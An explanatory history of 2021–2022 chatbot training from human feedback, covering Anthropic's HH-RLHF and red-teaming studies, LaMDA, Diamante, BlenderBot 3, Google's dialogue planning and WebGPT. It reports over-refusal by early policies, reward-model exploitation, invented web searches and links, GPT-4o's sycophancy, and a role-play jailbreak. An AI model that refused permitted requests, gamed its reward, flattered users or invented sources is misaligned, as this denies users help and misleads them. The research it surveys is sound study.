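Good human comparisons are expensive, so Askell and colleagues tried to reduce the number they needed. They added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language training and training on human comparisons. This stage used millions of pairs of texts from public websites. The better text in each pair was a more popular answer on Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), a more popular comment on Reddit, or a Wikipedia passage before someone vandalised it.

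They found that it was better not to teach the model these rankings directly. If text A ranked above text B, they made two new pairs by adding labels:

- "GOOD: A" should score higher than "BAD: A"
- "BAD: B" should score higher than "GOOD: B"

The model then has to judge each text as good or bad, without placing both on one scale. With 500 pairs for the final training stage, this version led to about 5% higher accuracy than pretraining on the rankings. With 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2%. The researchers suggested that the rankings in the final task may differ greatly from those of Reddit users, and that a model that has learned a firm ranking must first unlearn it. A small experiment with synthetic data supported this.

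When the final stage of training used only 500 pairs, pretraining clearly helped models with more than about a billion parameters but not smaller ones. Anthropic used pretraining for all the reward models in its next study.

### Conversations with a choice at every turn

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, April 2022) described the full system. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any task that could be done in text. At each turn, the worker saw two replies, chose one, and continued the conversation from it. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

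In the helpfulness version of the task, workers asked for advice or help and chose the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to make the model misbehave and chose the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers also marked how strong each preference was, and the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally.

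The comparisons came in three sets, and the models that produced the replies improved from one to the next.

| Set | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model with best-of-n sampling, usually n = 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | A series of policies trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

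Nearly all the red-teaming data therefore came from the weakest model. The researchers called the first two sets combined the static data, and ran most of their experiments on it.

Most workers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and the others from Upwork. Early in the project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept the workers whose writing was sophisticated and varied, assuming that good writers would also be good judges. They did not select workers by how often their choices agreed with anyone else's.

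On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the workers chose the same reply about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in Stiennon and colleagues' study of summaries. Bai and colleagues called the 63% figure poor, but they suspected that the sample was unusually hard because their reward models also did several percent worse on it than on the full test set.

The researchers had tried to check quality by having workers review each other's conversations. This didn't work well because workers who chose difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a strict agreement test could have removed some of the most useful workers. But without one, the labels contained a lot of noise. Anthropic published the comparisons, so outside researchers could later audit them.

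Anthropic told workers that "lying isn't helpful", but they did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with links to web pages that didn't exist.

### How well the reward models predicted people's choices

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. For the helpfulness data, they fitted this approximate formula:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

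P is the number of parameters and D is the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point and doubling the model's size adds about half a point. The gain from more data is close to what Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries.

A reward model's scores should also predict how often people will prefer one reply to another. Models trained only on helpfulness data did this very well. Those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring reply a little more often than the scores predicted.

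The reward model's accuracy dropped when both replies in a pair had high scores. Good replies are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the training data contained fewer of them. This is a problem for reinforcement learning, which pushes the policy towards high-scoring replies, where the reward model is least reliable.

The largest reward model chose the better answer 86% of the time on the test that Anthropic's researchers had written in 2021. Google researchers had reported an average human score of 75% on the same test. Most of the model's errors were close calls, but it was confidently wrong in three cases, all of them failures of honesty.

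In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In the better answer, the assistant said it did not know and suggested Google. In the other, it claimed to have searched the web and gave a fluent explanation with wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher.

People had written both answers, and the reward model had been trained only on text from language models, which may explain part of the mistake. The mistake is still worrying because reinforcement learning trains the policy toward whatever earns a high score, so the policy can learn to make things up if confident invention scores well.

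### Testing one reward model against another

Anthropic trained the policy with PPO on about 137,000 prompts from the static comparisons and 369,000 written by a language model. The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value. Since the KL divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, the penalty lowered the reward by less than 0.1, and the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

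Because little constrained the policy, Anthropic's researchers needed a way to detect overoptimisation. The surest test is for people to compare versions of the policy from different stages of training, but this is slow and expensive. Instead, the researchers split the static comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained the policy against one model and used the other only to score the results.

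The two reward models gave very similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model supplying the reward gave higher scores than the other one, because the policy had learned to exploit quirks that the other model didn't share. Larger reward models were more robust to this than smaller ones.

This method can miss problems because both halves came from the same workers and the same kinds of conversation. If workers generally liked invented web links, for example, both reward models would score such links highly, and their scores would not diverge. Overoptimisation may therefore begin before the scores diverge and make it visible. OpenAI researchers measured the effect more directly later in 2022.

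### Reward and the square root of KL divergence

In these experiments, Bai and colleagues found that, for much of the training, the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the KL divergence.

Their explanation considers a small change to the policy. Suppose that training multiplies the probability of each answer y by 1 + εh(y), where h is positive for answers that become more likely and negative for those that become less likely, and ε is a small number. To a first approximation,

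gain in reward = ε × average of h(y)r(y)

KL divergence = ½ε² × average of h(y)²

where both averages are over the starting policy's answers. The reward changes in proportion to ε because nobody had optimised the starting policy for this reward, so it wasn't already at a peak. The KL divergence is at its minimum of zero when the policy hasn't changed, so it grows with ε². The reward therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence.

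The researchers took the pattern as a sign that most training stayed in the range where this approximation is accurate. They suggested that in this range the policy may be concentrating on good answers it could already give, and that a bend in the line might mark where it starts to learn something new. Stiennon and colleagues' results for best-of-n sampling, which only selects from existing answers, followed a similar curve.

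However, the straight line is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If the scores of the starting policy's answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best policy at any given KL divergence raises the average score by exactly s√(2KL). A policy could therefore change a great deal and still follow the line.

The pattern may be more useful for forecasting, because the lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel when all used the same reward models. A developer could train a small policy, measure the slope, and estimate how much a larger one would gain before training it. Bai and colleagues presented these uses as conjectures.

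### Weekly retraining

Reward models were least reliable at high scores because their training data contained few very good replies. To collect more, the researchers trained the best policy they could and had workers chat with it. They then added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly every week for about five weeks.

Anthropic's researchers called the procedure iterated online training. "Online" usually means updating the same model continuously, but they trained new models in each round. Because reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, they had workers chat with several versions of the model at once.

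The replies improved, according to the final reward model, but they also became harder to choose between. The model's accuracy in predicting workers' choices fell from 74% on the base set to 70% on the rejection-sampling set and 67% on the online set.

Workers clearly preferred the resulting policy to one trained on the static data. But the newer policy had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of the base set and another on the same number, about 15,000 from each of the three sets. All other settings were the same. Workers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

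This is good evidence that comparisons between better replies are more useful than the same number of comparisons between weaker ones. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-n sampling. The researchers also expected that the quality of the workers' judgments had risen during the project, which would have made the later comparisons better regardless of which model wrote the replies.

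The reward model's scores were still not always reliable after retraining. When workers compared versions of the final policy from different stages of training, its advantage over the starting model was much smaller than predicted from the scores. Much of the difference arose because the predictions used conversations in which other models had written the earlier replies, while in the workers' tests the models being compared wrote every reply.

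### Ability before and after training

OpenAI had reported an alignment tax for InstructGPT, but Bai and colleagues found that the effect depended on model size. They tested their models on general knowledge, common sense and story completion. When tested without worked examples in the prompt, the small models did considerably worse after training with human feedback, but the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With worked examples, the large models did about as well as they had before this training.

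The researchers concluded that the training had "essentially no cost" to performance in large models, a broader claim than their evidence supports. They didn't test translation or the reading test DROP, on which InstructGPT's scores had fallen a lot. On multiple-choice questions, they listed the options in the prompt, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Nearly all the comparisons also came from models with 52 billion parameters, which may have put smaller ones at a disadvantage.

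OpenAI's and Anthropic's results differed on HellaSwag, a test both used. PPO lowered the score of the largest InstructGPT model unless OpenAI mixed in the original training text, while Anthropic's large models improved without that text. The models, human data and question format all differed, so the cause isn't clear.

Anthropic also applied the training to models fine-tuned on Python code. The large ones became better at writing short programs, even though the human comparisons included almost no code. But adding a few example conversations to the prompt of the code model without this training helped slightly more. This suggests that the training mainly made it easier to draw out abilities the model already had, much as OpenAI had said of InstructGPT.

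Large models also did better on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, but Evans and colleagues later found a flaw in that version that can inflate scores. The researchers thought that methods other than human feedback would do more for honesty. They also did not claim to have reduced bias. The trained models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group tested, but their associations between gender and occupation remained very similar to those of the original models.

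### The comparison with hired writers

The most striking result in the study was that workers preferred the final model's replies to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. (A later section of the same paper gives 56%.)

Anthropic hired the writers on Upwork and asked them to write both sides of nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant's last reply and had the model write 17 alternatives. They chose the one that their reward model ranked in the middle, to avoid showing an unusually good sample. Workers compared this reply with the one the writer had written.

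A second model, trained only for helpfulness, beat the writers just 51% of the time. This was odd, since workers usually found it more helpful than the first model. The researchers suspected that the writers' prompts were unlike workers' usual conversations.

The researchers advised caution about the whole comparison. Many of the prompts were "softball questions", such as a request to explain fracking, and the researchers doubted that people would get much practical value from such conversations. They thought they could easily find questions on which people would do better than the model. When one of them asked whether five is greater than seven, the model said yes, and when challenged it gave a muddled reply that contradicted this.

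In another example, the model gave a fluent answer about the origin of the word "gaol", with mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Labellers can't penalise errors they don't notice, so the method doesn't train the policy to avoid them. The 57% therefore measures how good the replies looked to crowdworkers who did little checking.

### Why the harmlessness data taught refusal

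Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted even in the reward models. A model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful reply, and one trained only on red-teaming comparisons did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful one. In a red-teaming conversation, the reply that helps the user most is often the most harmful.

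Larger reward models performed better on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. When the researchers gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but only 1.5% in the largest. Larger models may be better at recognising the kind of request and scoring the reply accordingly.

The conflict was more serious during reinforcement learning. Many early policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy if a user expressed any unhappiness. They did this because they had learned to avoid harm faster than they had learned to help. Their scores were already near the top of the range in the human data on red-teaming prompts, but still in the middle on helpfulness prompts.

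This happened partly because refusing takes much less skill than writing a good answer. To refuse, a policy only has to recognise a suspicious request and say that it can't answer.

The way Anthropic collected the red-teaming data made this worse. Workers chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from it. Choosing the less harmful reply would have ranked the pair equally well, but the choice also affected what came next. After a few turns, the model had already begun to cooperate with a harmful request, and both of the next replies were likely to be bad. The comparisons could teach the reward model which of two bad replies was worse, but they contained few thoughtful replies at that point in a conversation, so a flat refusal scored about as high as anything could.

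The researchers would have preferred a model that explained what was wrong with a request and perhaps tried to talk the user out of it. They called such a model a "hostage negotiator". The policy had almost no chance to learn this behaviour from their data beyond the first turn.

Anthropic had asked workers to choose the more harmful reply because it wanted to explore how badly its models could behave. In early trials, it had them choose the less harmful reply instead, which confused some workers because they were also supposed to provoke harmful behaviour. The researchers partly fixed the policy by training it on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and they recommended that others have workers choose the best reply.

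Some of the problem remained in the final model. When the researchers asked it how to get rid of homeless people, it said it didn't understand the question. Google's chatbot LaMDA had answered the same prompt by saying that some people will always have bad luck and that one can offer to help. Anthropic's model also declined to say who the most beautiful person is, saying it had no opinions about beauty.

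### The red-teaming study of August 2022

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described Anthropic's red-teaming in more detail four months later, in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They collected and published 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers to make a model misbehave. About 50 of the workers made around 80% of the attempts. Workers rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation.

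The study compared four kinds of model at three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The first was a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt, and the second used the 14 conversations from 2021. The third used best-of-16 sampling to pick the least harmful reply, and the fourth was trained with RLHF. Workers didn't know which kind they were talking to.

The model prompted with the 14 conversations was not clearly more resistant to attack than the plain model. This was surprising because Askell and colleagues had found that the same conversations reduced toxic language on a standard set of prompts. Ganguli and colleagues suggested that those fixed prompts were easier to handle than a person who keeps trying.

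The main finding was that models trained with RLHF became harder to red-team as they grew, while the other kinds showed no such trend. This trend appears in the reward model's scores for the worst reply in each conversation, but not in the workers' ratings of their own success, which showed no clear pattern with size for any kind of model. Because the RLHF models had been trained to raise the same reward model's scores, those scores can't show whether larger models became safer or just better at getting high scores from it.

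The workers rated the models that selected from 16 replies as the hardest to attack. The researchers thought these models were harmless mainly because they were evasive. A red-teaming test counts an evasive answer as a success, so a chatbot that refused everything would get a perfect score. The test doesn't measure whether a model would also avoid reasonable questions.

People also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack. Three reviewers rated a sample of 1,000 conversations on the same scale as the original workers. Agreement among the three reviewers and the original worker was 0.32, on a measure where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised agreement to 0.49.

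The workers didn't find every weakness. None of them tried to get the models to write harmful code. Judging some attacks, such as requests for bomb-making instructions, took specialist knowledge that the researchers weren't sure the workers had. Anthropic's own staff found that the RLHF model would produce offensive text if they asked it to play a malicious character, a type of attack missing from the published data. The study therefore sets a lower bound on what a determined user could have done in 2022.

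### From refusals to safe completions

Anthropic followed this work in December 2022 with Constitutional AI, which replaced the human harmlessness labels with AI feedback. Developers kept working for years on the wider problem of over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it could safely answer.

A model trained to refuse some requests has to judge the user's purpose from the request. A question about how a poison works might come from a novelist, a worried parent or a poisoner. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, any rule for such questions will either help the poisoner or turn away the novelist and the parent.

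OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training a model with a reward that depends on the safety of its answer instead of the apparent intent behind the request. Unsafe answers lose reward in proportion to how much harm they could do. Safe answers earn reward for being helpful, either directly or by offering a useful alternative. For instance, the model might explain a subject in general terms without giving actionable instructions.

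This removes the incentive to refuse flatly, which had troubled Anthropic in 2022, because a safe reply that also helps the user can now receive a higher reward than a safe refusal.

OpenAI tested its own method and reported that it made answers to dual-use questions, which can serve good or bad ends, both safer and more helpful, and that the remaining failures were less severe. It found these improvements in controlled experiments and in a comparison of two released models, GPT-5 and the older o3. The controlled experiments are the better evidence, because GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways.

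Researchers still disagree about how much a model should refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes refusal-based safety training as shallow and brittle, and reviews several methods that reward explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the boundary between requests to accept and requests to refuse, but changes the refusals so that they explain the problem and suggest something constructive.

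## Chatbots trained on ratings and user feedback, January to August 2022

OpenAI and Anthropic used PPO to train their assistants on human comparisons of replies. Several other chatbots of 2022 learned from other kinds of human feedback, and none of them used PPO. Google asked crowdworkers to judge single replies. Meta collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and written corrections, and Baidu inferred preferences from how annotators edited its chatbot's suggestions. A second Google team used ratings to plan several turns ahead.

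### LaMDA's yes-or-no ratings

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) described a family of Google dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters. Crowdworkers held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA about any topic they liked. Five other workers judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting, and the majority decided each label. A reply had to be sensible to count as specific, and specific to count as interesting.

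The extra labels discourage bland replies. If a user says "I love Eurovision", the reply "Me too" is sensible but would fit almost any conversation. An earlier test program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness.

Workers also judged replies from another 8,000 conversations against a list of safety objectives. In some of these conversations, they had tried to make the model violate the objectives.

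The researchers then fine-tuned LaMDA to predict the labels itself. After writing a candidate reply, the model reads the name of a quality, such as "SENSIBLE", and gives a probability that the label is 1. This takes only a few extra tokens because the model has already processed the conversation and the reply. LaMDA writes several candidates, discards those with a predicted safety below a threshold, and ranks the rest by

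score = 3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

LaMDA shows the user the top-ranked response. This is best-of-n sampling with yes-or-no classifiers in place of a reward model trained on comparisons. The researchers also used the classifiers to filter 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the pre-training data down to 800,000 good ones, then fine-tuned LaMDA to imitate them.

To improve LaMDA's factual accuracy, workers looked up the claims in its replies and rewrote the replies to match what they found. LaMDA learned to do the same from these demonstrations. In one conversation, it wrote in its first draft that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró. Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, but Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. After two searches, LaMDA dropped the claim and mentioned that Gascoigne had practised Japanese flower arrangement.

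The largest fine-tuned LaMDA model gave sensible replies 92.3% of the time, and known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made claims about the world. Larger models were more sensible and interesting even without fine-tuning, but they were hardly any safer. When LaMDA played Mount Everest in an educational chat, workers found 65% of its messages helpful, compared with 18% for the same model without fine-tuning.

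LaMDA's replies were more interesting than those crowdworkers wrote, but Thoppilan and colleagues called this a weak baseline because the workers had little incentive to be interesting. People still wrote much safer replies and supported their claims much better.

### Diamante's preferences from editing

Baidu's Diamante also shows the user the best of several candidate replies, but it learned from comparisons which one to choose. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback*, obtained these comparisons without paying for extra labels.

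An annotator started each conversation with a message in Chinese, and PLATO-XL, a chatbot with 11 billion parameters, suggested seven replies. Annotators used a suggestion unchanged 18% of the time, revised one 41% of the time and wrote their own reply 41% of the time. The conversation then continued from that reply. This process produced 6,838 conversations.

The researchers assumed that the annotator's final reply (H) was better than a suggestion the annotator hadn't used (M), and that both were better than a reply drawn at random from the dataset (R). If s is the score the model gives a reply, the preference loss is

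preference loss = −⅓ [ln σ(s_H − s_M) + ln σ(s_H − s_R) + ln σ(s_M − s_R)]

InstructGPT's ranking loss for three answers is an average over the three possible pairs. If the answers, ranked from best to worst, score 2, 1 and −1, the gaps between pairs are 1, 3 and 2, and the loss is (0.31 + 0.05 + 0.13)/3, or 0.16.

The same network writes the replies and scores them, and it learns both at once:

total loss = −ln p(H | conversation) + preference loss

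The first term trains the model to write what the annotator wrote. LaMDA learned to judge and to write in separate stages, and Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid the forgetting that can occur when a model learns tasks in sequence.

In the test, each version of PLATO-XL talked to itself from 50 opening messages. Crowdworkers scored the conversations from 0 to 2.

| Version | Coherence | Informativeness | Safety | Engagingness |
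|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original PLATO-XL | 1.79 | 1.62 | 1.79 | 1.24 |
| Trained on annotators' replies only | 1.91 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.60 |
| Joint training | 1.95 | 1.92 | 1.99 | 1.86 |

More than half of the gain in engagingness came from imitating the annotators' replies. The rest came with joint training, but in that version replies were also selected by preference score, while in the others they were selected by probability. The experiment therefore can't show whether joint training improved the replies the model generated or only how it ranked them. The ranking did improve, since the preference score put the annotator's reply ahead of all seven suggestions 54% of the time. Ranking by probability did so 11% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

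One weakness of the free labels is that a person had written or revised the preferred reply in 82% of cases, so the model could have learned partly to recognise human writing. Some of the unused suggestions may also have been nearly as good as the final reply. The random replies are even less informative, since rejecting them mostly requires noticing that they are off topic.

### Ratings against comparisons

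With separate ratings, developers decide how much each quality matters. LaMDA's formula gives sensibleness three times the weight of either specificity or interestingness. Suppose one reply has probabilities of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.2 for sensible, specific and interesting, and another has 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6. The second scores higher, 3.9 to 3.55, although it is more likely to make no sense. When labellers compare whole replies instead, they make this trade-off themselves, and developers never see the weights. Separate ratings also make faults easier to trace, because a low score shows which quality is missing.

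Ratings also use a fixed standard, so LaMDA's safety filter can reject every candidate reply if all of them are dangerous. A comparison still ranks one of them first. Anthropic ran into this problem with its red-teaming data, where workers often had to choose between two bad replies.

A yes-or-no label doesn't show degree. When more than 90% of replies are sensible, the label distinguishes few of them, but people can still say which of two sensible replies they prefer. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that their safety labels didn't distinguish mildly offensive replies from seriously harmful ones.

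Lu and colleagues argued that ranking replies works better than LaMDA's yes-or-no labels, citing Anthropic's 2021 study. That study is only indirect evidence, because it compared scoring with imitation and did not test ranking against yes-or-no labels on the same replies. Neither Google nor Baidu ran that test. DeepMind's Sparrow combined the two kinds of judgement in September 2022.

Choosing among candidates works only if the model has already written a good one, whereas PPO trains the model to write good replies more often. LaMDA and Diamante were trained to do this only by imitating selected text, and neither team compared its method with PPO.

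### Thumbs, comments and corrections

Meta's researchers wanted chatbots to keep learning from their users after release. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) tested which kinds of feedback would help. They collected 1,108 tasks for a chatbot, such as finding child-friendly resorts in the Bahamas, and paid crowdworkers to attempt them with models of about 3 billion parameters. Most of the models could search the web.

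The worker marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If it wasn't, the worker described the problem and then corrected the step that had gone wrong, by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant part of the search results or writing a better reply. The conversation continued from the correction, so one mistake didn't ruin the rest.

The researchers fine-tuned the models directly on the corrections. They also trained them to predict the workers' written comments, using a marker to distinguish comments from replies. They used the good-or-bad labels to train a small classifier that reranked candidate replies. They also tried DIRECTOR, a model that estimates whether each possible next token suits a good reply and combines this estimate with the token's ordinary probability. DIRECTOR can steer a reply as the model writes it, whereas reranking requires finished replies.

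Other workers then talked to the trained models. The table shows the share of replies they marked as good for two starting models, BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR.

| Feedback used in training | BlenderBot 2 | SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Good or bad, with reranking | 36.1% | 53.7% |
| Good or bad, with DIRECTOR | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Corrected replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
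| Corrections to each step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to each step and good or bad, with DIRECTOR | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to each step were the most useful single kind of feedback for both BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR. Corrected replies worked better than good-or-bad labels for BlenderBot 2 but not for SeeKeR, so labels can be as useful as corrected replies if the training method uses them well.

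Training on the good-or-bad labels helped individual replies more than whole conversations. Workers also gave each conversation a final rating out of 5, and four of the five models trained on these labels alone received a lower final rating than the model they started from. Most of the differences were small. The largest drop, from 3.09 to 2.83, came from fine-tuning BlenderBot 2 on the candidates that the classifier scored highest. The fine-tuned model's share of good replies had risen to 36.4%, so approval of single replies was a poor guide to the final rating.

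### BlenderBot 3 in public

In August 2022, Meta opened a chatbot with 175 billion parameters to adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (*BlenderBot 3*, 2022) had trained it on the crowdworkers' corrections and many public dialogue datasets. On the same kind of tasks, workers marked 64.8% of its replies as good, compared with 43.0% for the language model it was built from, which had worked examples in its prompt. Corrections to small models therefore seem to help much larger ones too, although the other datasets must account for some of the gain.

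Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and those who disliked a message could choose a reason from a menu. Users liked 4.0% of 9,197 messages from the largest model, disliked about 3%, and gave no feedback on the other 93%. Meta had not trained the released model on this feedback but planned to use it in later versions.

To check the public's ratings, Shuster and colleagues had crowdworkers judge messages that users had already rated. The researchers mostly did not know whether those users were hostile. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. But the researchers counted a message as disliked if any one of three workers disliked it. If each worker independently disliked 11% of the messages that users had liked, this rule alone would produce the 30% disagreement. The public's likes may therefore have been more reliable than the 70% figure suggests.

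The researchers also compared BlenderBot 3, which could search the web, with OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on questions about recent news. Judges found BlenderBot 3 more up to date in 82% of cases and OpenAI's model more sensible in 57%, and they rated the two about equally truthful. The comparison doesn't test PPO, because OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 without it.

### False and hostile feedback

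Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to BlenderBot 3 as bad, and 42% of those as rude or inappropriate. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied what would happen if a model learned from people who send such messages. They trained a classifier on 200 messages labelled safe or unsafe, about ten from each simulated user.

With honest labels, the classifier's error rate was 4%. When half of the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time, it rose to 31%.

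The researchers' best defence trains models on part of the data and uses them to predict the remaining labels. It removes every user whose labels disagree with the predictions too often, then removes any disagreeing labels from the users who are left. This cut the error rate to 12%. Judging each label without considering the user's other labels achieved 19% at best, and perfect removal of the trolls' data would have given 8%. When everyone is honest, the defence raises the error rate from 4% to 5% because it discards some correct labels.

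The filter failed against users who wrote subtly abusive messages and always marked them as safe. The error rate was 21% without the filter and 28% with it. The training data contained no correctly labelled messages of this kind, so the models had little basis for identifying the false labels.

These figures come from a small simulation in which half the users are hostile, and they measure the mistakes of a safety classifier, not a chatbot. Ju and colleagues also did not test whether errors would build up if a model learned from its users repeatedly.

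### Planning over several turns

A thumbs-up, thumbs-down or comparison usually applies to a single reply, but *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Ryu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system trained to consider the rest of the conversation. The system handled conversations about animals in Google Assistant. Other programs proposed up to 30 sentences, such as a fact about lions or an offer to play a sound, and the system chose one at a time until the reply was complete.

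A dozen annotators had rated the sentences in about 20,000 conversations on a scale from −3 to 7. An older version of the system chose the sentence with the highest expected rating. The new version used Q-learning, where Q(x, a) is the estimated long-term value of choosing sentence a at point x in the conversation. Training moves Q(x, a) towards

r + γ max Q(x′, a′)

where r is the sentence's rating, x′ is the next point in the conversation, and a′ is any sentence available there. The discount γ, which was 0.95 in the most successful version, makes later ratings count for less.

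Suppose a fact would earn a rating of 5 and end the conversation, while a question would earn 3 and lead to two more sentences rated 5 each. The older system would choose the fact. With γ = 0.95, the question is worth 3 + 4.75 + 4.51, or about 12.3, so the new system would ask it. PPO can also optimise such a total, but OpenAI and Anthropic rewarded each reply separately.

However, annotators gave a positive rating to any sentence that fitted the conversation, so the total also rises when a conversation goes on longer. The objective therefore rewards longer conversations whether users are enjoying the chat or need more turns to get an answer.

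Google tested the system on real users in December 2021 and January 2022. Conversations with the best version were about 30% longer than with the older method. Explicit thanks and praise rose by 32%, and explicit complaints such as "shut up" fell by 18%. The system also asked more questions, and users rejected its suggestions 112% more often but accepted them just 8% more often. The increase in praise is better evidence of satisfaction than the extra length, although such comments were rare.

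### Paid annotators and the public

Before the live test, Google's annotators talked to each version without knowing which it was. They gave the lowest average score, 5.17, to the version that later did best with the public. The version they rated highest, at 6.53, did slightly worse than the older system in the live test, and complaints rose by 27%.

Cohen and colleagues suggested that annotators tend to judge replies one by one and will continue a conversation after it has become awkward, when a real user could leave. The annotators' favourite version also used a lower discount factor (γ = 0.8), so its training put less weight on later turns. The annotators' scores varied widely, with 200 conversations per version, so the exact ranking may be partly due to chance. Even so, their ratings predicted poorly which version would hold users' attention.

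Feedback from the public is more useful for showing what people want to talk about and when they lose interest than for judging accuracy and safety, which requires people with the time to do it carefully. Google paid people to check LaMDA's claims against sources, which few users would do for a casual question. BlenderBot 3's users left most messages unrated, and those who rated messages may differ from those who didn't.

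Developers were still training on public ratings in 2025. That year, OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward for an update to GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic.

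## Sparrow's written rules and cited evidence, September 2022

A person comparing two chatbot answers often can't tell which one is correct. OpenAI's WebGPT (December 2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (March 2022), two question-answering systems, quoted their sources so that labellers could check each answer against the quotation. In September 2022, DeepMind presented Sparrow, a dialogue agent that also cited evidence. People judged its conversations against written rules, one rule at a time.

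### Quoted sources in WebGPT and GopherCite

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues trained GPT-3 to look up answers with a text-only web browser. At each step, the model receives a written summary of its earlier actions and the current page. It then issues one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. When it has collected enough quotations, it writes an answer based on them.

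Contractors demonstrated this process about 6,000 times, taking roughly 15 minutes each time. They also compared the model's answers about 21,500 times, taking around 10 minutes per comparison. Nearly all the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

The contractors only had to judge whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported a claim, which is easier than finding out whether the claim was true and leaves less room for disagreement. They agreed with each other 73% of the time, about as often as the labellers for OpenAI's summaries and InstructGPT, but the tasks differ too much for the comparison to show what effect the references had.

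The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one its reward model scored highest. People preferred its answers to the contractors' own 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed all references and hired new contractors.

Reinforcement learning helped less than best-of-n sampling. People preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the model trained only on demonstrations 68% of the time, and preferred the PPO model's answers to that same baseline 58% of the time. PPO had moved the policy about 12 nats from its starting point, while best-of-64 sampling moves it at most 3.2. Best-of-64 sampling may have done better partly because a model with 64 attempts can visit many more websites, and the reward model can then pick the attempt that found the best information.

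Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) used a simpler search in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. Their 280-billion-parameter model, GopherCite, sends the user's question to Google unchanged. It then writes an answer from one of the pages Google returns and adds a quotation. The software limits the quotation to text that appears on that page, so the quotation is always exact.

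Raters marked an answer as plausible if it was a reasonable reply to the question, and as supported if the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose the better of two answers, and the reward model learned to predict both kinds of judgement. Like the raters, the model received the quotation but not the rest of the page.

GopherCite's answers were both plausible and supported for 80% of 115 short factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. When the researchers used the reward model's scores as a measure of confidence and replaced the lowest-scoring 30% of answers with "I don't know", the figures for the remaining answers rose to about 90% and 80%.

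A real quotation can still support a false answer. Menick and colleagues found no improvement in truthfulness on TruthfulQA, partly because a page about a fictional world can also support a claim. WebGPT did better than GPT-3 on this benchmark, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Its labellers had instructions to consider how trustworthy a source was, which may have helped. WebGPT still gave some false answers, such as that you can make a wish come true "by the power of thought".

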